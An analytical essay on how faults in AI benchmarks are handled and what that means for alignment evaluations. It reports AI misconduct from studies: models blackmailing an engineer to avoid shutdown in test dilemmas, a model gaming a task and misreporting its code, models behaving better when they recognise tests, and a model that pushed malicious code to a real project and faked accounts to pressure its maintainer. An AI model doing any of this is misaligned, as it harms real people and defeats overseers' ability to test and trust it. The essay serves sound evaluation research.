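*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was designed to test whether language models repeat misconceptions picked up from human writing. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These models answered in their own words, but many later researchers used a multiple-choice version, which is easier to grade.

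The multiple-choice version had a flaw: the options alone could give away the right answer. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, because the builders had first written them as reference answers for grading free answers. Suppose a question asks what the moon is made of, and the options are "rock", "cheese", "cheddar" and "some kind of cheese". Only one option can be right, and it can't be "cheddar", because then "cheese" would be right too. "Rock" is also the only option that isn't cheese.

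Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 of the real questions and calculated that someone who combined these two rules could score nearly 80% without knowing anything about the subjects, compared with about 22% by guessing. When they had a language model apply the rules without seeing the questions, it scored 67%.

TruthfulQA's creators accepted the criticism and released a version with two options per question in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception, and tried to match its length and format to the right one. They also argued that past results were probably valid. If the extra options had been helping models, capable models should have scored higher on the old version than on the new one. Nearly all scored higher on the new one, and the two sets of scores were closely correlated.

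This argument excludes heavy use of the rules but not moderate use, because a model that guesses between the new version's two options is right half the time. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. If it guesses the rest, it scores 80% on the new version and 68% on an old version with five options. If it instead used the rules on the old version and got 40% of the unknown questions right, it would score 76%. The rules would have added 8 points, but its old score would still be lower than its new one.

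The revision was what Chinn and Brewer call a peripheral change. The benchmark's builders acknowledged and explained the fault and fixed the format, but still held that the benchmark had measured truthfulness.

The repair dealt with the known rules but left other cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options alone. The model chose correctly on 83% of the revised questions; guessing would score 50%. This is another partial-input baseline, so it shows that the cues exist but not that other models use them.

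Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for cues that people could understand. They described each answer by six surface features, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. A simple classifier using only these features reached 68.9%. According to the paper's companion web page, the main reason is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

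That link is partly legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and "no" is often the right answer, just as "animal" in an SNLI hypothesis is often a good reason to expect entailment. Namjoo and colleagues still thought the answers in a general test of truthfulness should be harder to guess from such cues. They removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking therefore did not depend much on these six features, although the cleaned set could still contain other cues.

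Some hallucination tests, which require a model to recognise invented answers, were worse. In one part of the HaluEval benchmark, false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from that part. A rule that judged answers only by their length could score 93.3% on HaluEval's questions, but GPT-3.5 scored only 62.6%, so it evidently made little use of length. That supports the general form of the TruthfulQA builders' defence, since a model may not use even a very strong cue.

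Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with free answers, which a second model checks against a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, even a small checking model scored 0.97 for agreement with a rule-based grader, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring. On other benchmarks, the change of method significantly altered the ranking of several models. Moritz Hardt, the main defender of benchmarks as rankings, co-wrote the paper.

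### Safety scores that tracked general ability

Even a test without shortcuts can measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. If they do not, a company can practice what the paper calls safetywashing, which is training a larger model, reporting its higher safety scores and presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety.

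They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8k, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models, and it gives each model a single capability score,

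cᵢ = Σ wⱼzᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety and compared the two orders. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. With five models, identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. If the top two models swap places and so do the bottom two, the result is 0.8.

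The table shows some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising models, using questions on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
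| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability benchmark was. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with negative correlations, which is worrying for a different reason.

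Calibration tests can end up measuring accuracy because of how they are scored. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Model A is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while Model B is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and A gets 0.09 while B gets 0.24, so A looks much better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

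A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure safety, since a real safety property can improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this, but think researchers should then work on problems that greater capability will not solve. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

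TruthfulQA's creators agreed that the highest scores now often went to the most capable models, but they interpreted this differently. They pointed out that a good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to use it truthfully. If every company trained its models to be truthful, they argued, the remaining differences would come mostly from knowledge, even if TruthfulQA had helped the companies do so. As evidence, they noted that models without this additional training scored well below chat models of similar ability.

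This is a good defence of using TruthfulQA to compare one developer's model before and after training, but a poor defence of using it to compare models from different companies, because a higher score may only mean that a model knows more. The correlation can also change over time. In the original experiments, larger models were usually less truthful, but more capable models later scored higher on the same questions. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and that developers check it again as training methods change.

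They doubted that written advice would be enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose context settles the answer. Its builders present these questions as a control, and scores on them have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Google DeepMind and other developers still reported those scores as a measure of safety, and so, in Chinn and Brewer's terms, ignored the builders' warning.

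### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this behavior.

The researchers first generated thousands of similarly structured dilemmas, kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. In another version, they prompted the model to explain its ethical reasons in its responses. They also tried data in which a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

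| Training data | Amount | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on the test alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits for misconduct in other situations. Training directly on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct there, but training on the advice data did, and the model trained that way had the best overall result. A near-zero rate on the original test therefore could not show which model was better aligned.

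Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had already shown the same gap. Anthropic had trained it and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. McCoy and colleagues had run into the same problem when they trained BERT on examples like those in HANS.

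The company had trained the model on the same type of problem as the test, so the test no longer indicated how the model would behave elsewhere. This was not leakage in the narrow sense, because the training dilemmas were new. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

The researchers suspected that earlier safety training had consisted mainly of ordinary conversations, so the model had not learned how to behave when it could act for itself. They thought that in unfamiliar dilemmas it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including stories about dangerous AI. If so, changing the model's expectations about how AIs behave should improve its behavior, even without training examples that resembled the test. When they trained a model on documents about the company's principles for Claude and on stories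 in which AIs behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Of the developer responses described so far, this response comes closest to what Chinn and Brewer call a change of theory. The researchers stopped believing that a low score on the test meant they had fixed the problem, but kept the broader belief that training can align a model if its data are good enough. The main weakness of their evidence is that Anthropic trained the models, designed the audits and reported the results. The audits are also tests, and a later model might learn to pass them for the wrong reason too.

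### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial, and its training may have taught it to behave better when those signs are present. Image classifiers never posed this problem, because a classifier cannot work out that a picture belongs to ImageNet and behave better as a result.

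The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure alone does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

How much awareness matters depends on the difference it makes to behaviour. If a model recognises a share *p* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it does not, the test will show a misconduct rate of

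pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a model recognises 96% of test cases as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 20% of the rest. The test would show a misbehaviour rate of 1.8%, but the model would misbehave in 20% of real situations that it did not mistake for tests. Evaluators could restrict their analysis to the cases it did not recognise, but a test of 1,000 cases would include only 40 of these. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true misbehaviour rate in such cases could plausibly be as high as 7%. If the model misbehaved equally often in recognised and unrecognised cases, its awareness of being tested would not affect the result.

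Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% cannot be compared directly with AISI's 96%, which came from different tests and included every case where the model considered that it might be being tested.

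cheema objects that the company hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model, took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

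peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison covers a single task and a single added sentence, chosen from an earlier post because it gave the test away so openly, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work that out. The model may also have taken the sentence as a hint about what was wanted. But the experiment measures what Anthropic's percentages leave out, the difference in behaviour.

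On most of peralice's other tasks, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated. When the automatic grader reported cheating, peralice at first suspected faults in the grader, which would have meant rejecting the data. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code.

According to cheema, Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before Mythos 5.2 appeared, argued, partly from the company's alignment assessment, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covered. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

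Chinn and Brewer would call this holding the data in abeyance. Anthropic accepts that its models are sometimes aware of being tested and has published little about how much this changes the results, but it still counts its alignment assessments as evidence of safety. The August conclusion may be right, since it also rests on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the newer ones. But a well-behaved model and a model that is good at recognising tests would both be expected to show a low rate of misconduct in tests.

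### When the alarm may be hollow

Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, examined claims that AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some observers thought she had invented a word, but she may only have named the water and then the bird. In 1979, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs had imitated or responded to his teachers' signs.

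Summerfield and colleagues saw three of the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers attributed human traits to models too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A model that threatens an engineer in a contrived story may be pursuing its own goal, or it may be continuing the story as the prompt suggests. Summerfield and colleagues wanted studies that could distinguish scheming from simpler explanations, and they did not rule scheming out.

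The critics accept that the models wrote the alarming outputs but dispute what others concluded from them. A member of Anthropic's alignment team gave this view some support by telling a journalist that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. A demonstration chosen for that purpose can be accurate and still provide little evidence of how often models behave that way.

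There are good replies to the sceptics. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, which matters for a system that people use millions of times. And a model only playing a villain can still do harm if it has access to real tools. Kutasov and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a different name. But they regarded this as a gap in the model's training, and their attempts to fill it reduced the misconduct.

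In July 2026, one test affected real people. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

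The network was simulated, and the model had written, wrongly, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. If the misconduct depended on that mistake, the incident would show poor judgement about what was real, but not a willingness to harm people. AISI ran the kind of experiments the sceptics had asked for, which could distinguish this innocent explanation from others.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about situations in which it had attacked, it frequently said that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar problems,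 though less prominently.

These results are strong evidence against the innocent explanation, but they do not rule it out. The recreated targets were not real, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation has reason to doubt any statement that a person in it is real. The model's answers to direct questions only partly address this objection, because what it says when asked may differ from what determines its actions during a task. The original incident matters because the maintainer was real and the model attacked anyway.

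AISI took the misconduct seriously despite the model's stated belief that the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons this way. Their advice is close to a change of theory for anyone who had assumed that such reasoning makes the behaviour harmless. Anthropic investigated the incident separately, also accepted the finding, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

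UK AISI also changed its own practice. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, before resuming most of its work around the start of October. These precautions would have been sensible whichever explanation was right.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. AISI had checked whether Mythos 5 would still attack when told that its target was real, but settling the disagreement would require checking whether the newer models still hold back when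 nothing suggests a test.

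## Which lessons carry over to alignment evidence

Developers and regulators use alignment tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The history of capability benchmarks suggests five lessons about how people will handle faults in those tests. All five are inferences that nobody has tested systematically on alignment tests, although published work on safety evaluation supports parts of each.

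### Blaming the test and sparing the inference

When someone finds a fault in an alignment test, researchers will probably blame that test without examining the inference from test scores to behaviour. A specific fault points to a repair that the test's builders can make. All tests rely on the inference, so nobody in particular has to defend it.

Researchers repaired SNLI, VQA and TruthfulQA separately, and mostly kept assuming that a good enough test would measure the ability it was named for. By default, Eriksson and colleagues excluded papers proposing new benchmarks from their review of critiques, partly because many such papers hardly question the assumptions behind benchmark testing. This judgment is an impression from wide reading rather than a count.

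Freiesleben and Zezulka write the missing step as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. A repaired test gives better scores but does nothing to support the assumptions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, identify two such assumptions in tests that ask a model what it would do in a described situation. The first is that the model's answers predict what it does as an agent, with software connecting it to tools and memory. The second is that its behaviour carries over to other relevant situations. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would find the news in one email among others about lunch plans, office chat and a fire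 safety policy, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself. They call their evidence against the first assumption preliminary.

Even a realistic test of an agent may not establish how a product behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical systems that use the same model. One relays the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before recommending anything. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two systems.

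These papers are the best objection to the lesson, because they examine the inference directly. Blaming the test can also be correct, as it largely was for HANS. The lesson therefore applies better to people who publish and quote scores than to the field as a whole. The lesson would be wrong if developers routinely stated their assumptions beside their scores and withdrew a conclusion when an assumption failed.

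### Checks and caveats that leave the headline alone

Another possible lesson is that controls that are easy to run spread faster than restrained claims. A partial-input baseline takes little computing, whereas a developer that claims less than its rivals may lose customers. Some builders of inference datasets now report hypothesis-only scores, and many developers screen for leaked questions, but companies still present results on a coding benchmark as evidence of reasoning.

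But effort can't be the whole explanation. Error bars take little effort to add, yet few of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review reported them. Some ways of qualifying claims also spread easily. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but only 34% specified which risks they did not cover.

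A better version of the lesson is that checks and caveats spread when they don't overturn the headline result. The footnotes on SWE-bench Pro scores and Anthropic's remarks about evaluation awareness are consistent with this, but it remains a conjecture. Nobody has measured how quickly controls or restrained claims spread, so there is no direct evidence that either spreads faster than the other.

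UK AISI provides a counterexample. It built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests, checked how many known cases the monitor missed, and told readers to treat its counts as lower bounds. AISI does not sell models, which suggests that commercial incentives matter more than the effort of checking.

### Replacements built the same way

A replacement benchmark tends to have the same fault as the one it replaces unless its builders change how they make it. Many faults come from the process that produced the questions, and builders have reason to reuse a process that already works at scale. SWE-bench Pro took its tests from the histories of software projects, as SWE-bench Verified had, and many of those tests were unfair for the same reason. OpenAI uses capability scores in its safety decisions, so it warns that such flaws can also misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments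 that a model is safe enough.

The audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues supports the premise that how a benchmark is built matters. Two trained coders checked benchmarks for eight features of how a model works with its users, such as whether it clarifies vague requests. Chatbot Arena at least partly covered four of the features. Arena-Hard, whose builders filtered requests from the Arena and scored the answers differently, covered one. WildBench, which drew on more than a million real conversations but graded single responses, covered two. None of the 16 benchmarks in the full audit measured whether a model helps users check its answers. The eight features come from research on human–computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a different list would have produced a different audit.

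Some replacement benchmarks improve on their predecessors without a new method. Reviewers made SWE-bench Verified by removing many unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. A new method can also introduce new faults. Chatbot Arena made memorisation harder but let companies try many private versions of a model. The documented cases may be unrepresentative, because critics have little reason to write about a replacement that worked.

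The lesson is therefore a useful warning, but it need not hold in every case. It suggests checking a new test first for whatever caused the fault in the old one. For example, if a model behaved well because a dilemma looked staged, a hundred new dilemmas written in the same way may look staged too.

### Why a stable order is not enough

The best defence of capability benchmarks is that they can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. This defence does not apply to deployment decisions, which depend on how often a model will cause harm.

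Suppose a company expects a million relevant requests a day and will release a model only if it expects at most 20 serious failures among them. In a very large test, Model A fails once in 100,000 requests and Model B once in 10,000. The company does not know how closely the test matches real use.

| How the test compares with real use | A's failures per day | B's failures per day | Safer model | Models the company should release |
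|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 100 | A | A |
| Understates failures tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | A | Neither |
| Overstates failures tenfold | 1 | 10 | A | Both |

Model A is safer in every row, but the right decision is different each time.

Measuring the absolute rate takes a lot of testing. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained control systems, gives a formula for tests without failures. After *N* clean trials, one can be confident at level 1 − δ that the failure rate is below about

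1 − δ^(1/N).

About 45 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%. The invented company's limit is 1 in 50,000, which would take about 115,000 such trials to show. Even if the test is accurate and Model A meets the limit, it has only about a one-in-three chance of completing that many trials without a failure.

Safety tests can rank models consistently even when the measured scores vary widely. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the instructions for the model that judged their answers. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.89, but the measured rate of harmful answers about copyrighted material varied by 39.6 percentage points. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found a similar gap between a single model's risk scores and its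 safety labels. The model gave the unsafe scene in a pair the higher risk score 88.0% of the time, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0% of pairs.

Even an accurate failure rate is not enough to determine how much harm a model does, because harm also depends on how many people use the model and how serious its failures are. Yu and colleagues tested models on invented conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the researchers estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as great for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they estimated that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of people harmed.

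A company can sometimes judge whether a new model is safe enough by comparing it with an older one. If the older model has run for a year with an acceptable number of failures, and the new model is reliably safer, the company may not need an absolute measurement. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) similarly graded models partly by comparing them with reference models, but it also set a fixed limit of 0.1% unsafe responses for its low-risk grade. The company's comparison works only if the new model has similar users, tasks and permissions, and is no better than the old one at recognising tests. Companies may well give a more capable model harder tasks and wider permissions.

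Model rankings may also differ between benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20 ranked last at refusing harmful tasks but first at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data.

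The benchmarks covered different risks, so this disagreement does not show that any of them is faulty. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found more consistency in 24 models across 904 scenarios. Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others, though self-preservation was a notable exception. Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

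This lesson is the best supported of the five because it follows from what the decision requires and would hold even if every ranking were perfect.

### Hollow evidence in both directions

Showing that evidence is hollow does not show that the opposite conclusion is true. In probability terms,

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. If E is equally likely whether or not H is true, it should not change anyone's mind.

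Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 70% chance of being safe. The evaluator believes that safe models always pass a certain test and unsafe ones pass half the time, so a pass raises the estimate to 82%. If the evaluator then learns that unsafe models always pass too, the estimate should return to 70% and go no lower.

The same reasoning applies to alarming results. An evaluator might start with a 10% chance that a model schemes. If schemers would commit blackmail in a test story 80% of the time and other models would do so 20% of the time, seeing blackmail raises the estimate to 31%. If models that merely continue the story turn out to blackmail just as often as schemers, the estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero.

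People inferred too much from high SNLI scores, and some critics then inferred too much from the hypothesis-only result. Summerfield and colleagues avoid the critics' mistake in their critique of scheming research, where they call current methods too weak to support strong claims "either way".

These lessons also suggest checking some alarming results by repeating the test with a conflict unrelated to shutdown. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, which looks like self-preservation. It might waver just as much if its instructions favoured one dessert but it also learned that another was better. That would weaken the evidence for self-preservation, although a model that sometimes fails to shut down would still be a practical problem.

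The lesson has an exception when the reason the evidence is hollow is itself informative. If a model passed because it recognised the test and hid behaviour it would otherwise have shown, the evaluator should put the probability that it is safe below the original 70%. BERT's reliance on shared words had no such implication. If a company requires positive evidence of safety before release, a hollow test is also a reason to wait, even when it is not evidence of danger.

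### How alignment evidence differs

One difference is evaluation awareness. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that alignment tests assume a model follows the same policy in tests and in use. If it doesn't, the same record of good behaviour could come from several policies that differ sharply outside the test.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who measure awareness by how often models disclose it could therefore conclude that it is falling when it is rising. New questions exposed memorisation in arithmetic, but new alignment scenarios won't help if the model recognises those as tests too.

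The failures that matter most may be rare. One serious act of misconduct can matter a great deal, whereas one wrong answer hardly affects a capability score. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while ten million uses will almost certainly produce it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. For each question, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model has not given one. They then use the ten riskiest questions to project how high the risk will go as the number of questions grows. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones.

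*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. Its algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. Developers can check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistics. They must still know how their test tasks differ from those in real use. The algorithm can't be expected to forecast a failure that appears only after months of use or when a model gains new abilities.

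The company that runs an alignment test often also sells the model. Companies have the same conflict of interest over capability scores, but outsiders could test image classifiers on new photographs, whereas they may not have access to an unreleased model or its internal states. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes independent auditors with secure access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company.

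Under the proposal, an audit finding would state its assumptions and expire when an important one stopped being true. This would address the neglected step of inferring behaviour from a score. But an auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, so Brundage and colleagues call for other ways to fund the work.

Ordinary use is also less likely to correct mistaken beliefs about alignment. Programmers soon notice if a model with a high coding score cannot fix their software. They may not notice misconduct that is rare or concealed, and the person harmed may not be a customer. Companies collect usage data, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that measures such as clicks and completed tasks mainly show whether a system serves the company's goals. Use does reveal some failures, but the correction often comes only after someone has been harmed. *Pressure Reveals Character* cites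 233 recorded AI incidents in 2024, up 56% in a year, though wider use and better reporting could explain part of the increase.

### Whether alignment research starts ahead

Alignment researchers may handle these problems better because misleading measures were already a central concern of their field, which had long studied systems that satisfy an objective in an unintended way. Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research but acknowledge that more studies now use control conditions and statistics, and that some researchers have registered parts of their analysis in advance. In December 2025, UK AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

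*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares misconduct rates forecast from simulated deployment with the rates in about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. They also studied whether models are less likely to suspect a test in simulated deployment than in handmade tests, and whether outsiders could apply the method to public data. The study forecasts absolute rates because deciding whether to deploy a model requires them, and a ranking doesn't provide them. The conversations came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and were filtered further, so they may not represent all use.

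Most published safety benchmarks are less careful. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 81% of the 210 benchmarks tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, and two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Li, Fung and colleagues found that nobody had validated agent-safety benchmarks against data on real incidents. TruthfulQA's builders replaced its flawed multiple-choice format about three years after publishing the benchmark, roughly as long as researchers took to report SNLI's artifacts. The optimistic view therefore fits the leading developers and institutes better than it fits the field's ordinary benchmarks.

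Researchers may find a fault early and still not change their conclusions. Anthropic changed a conclusion after its experiments with training on dilemmas, but not after measuring evaluation awareness.
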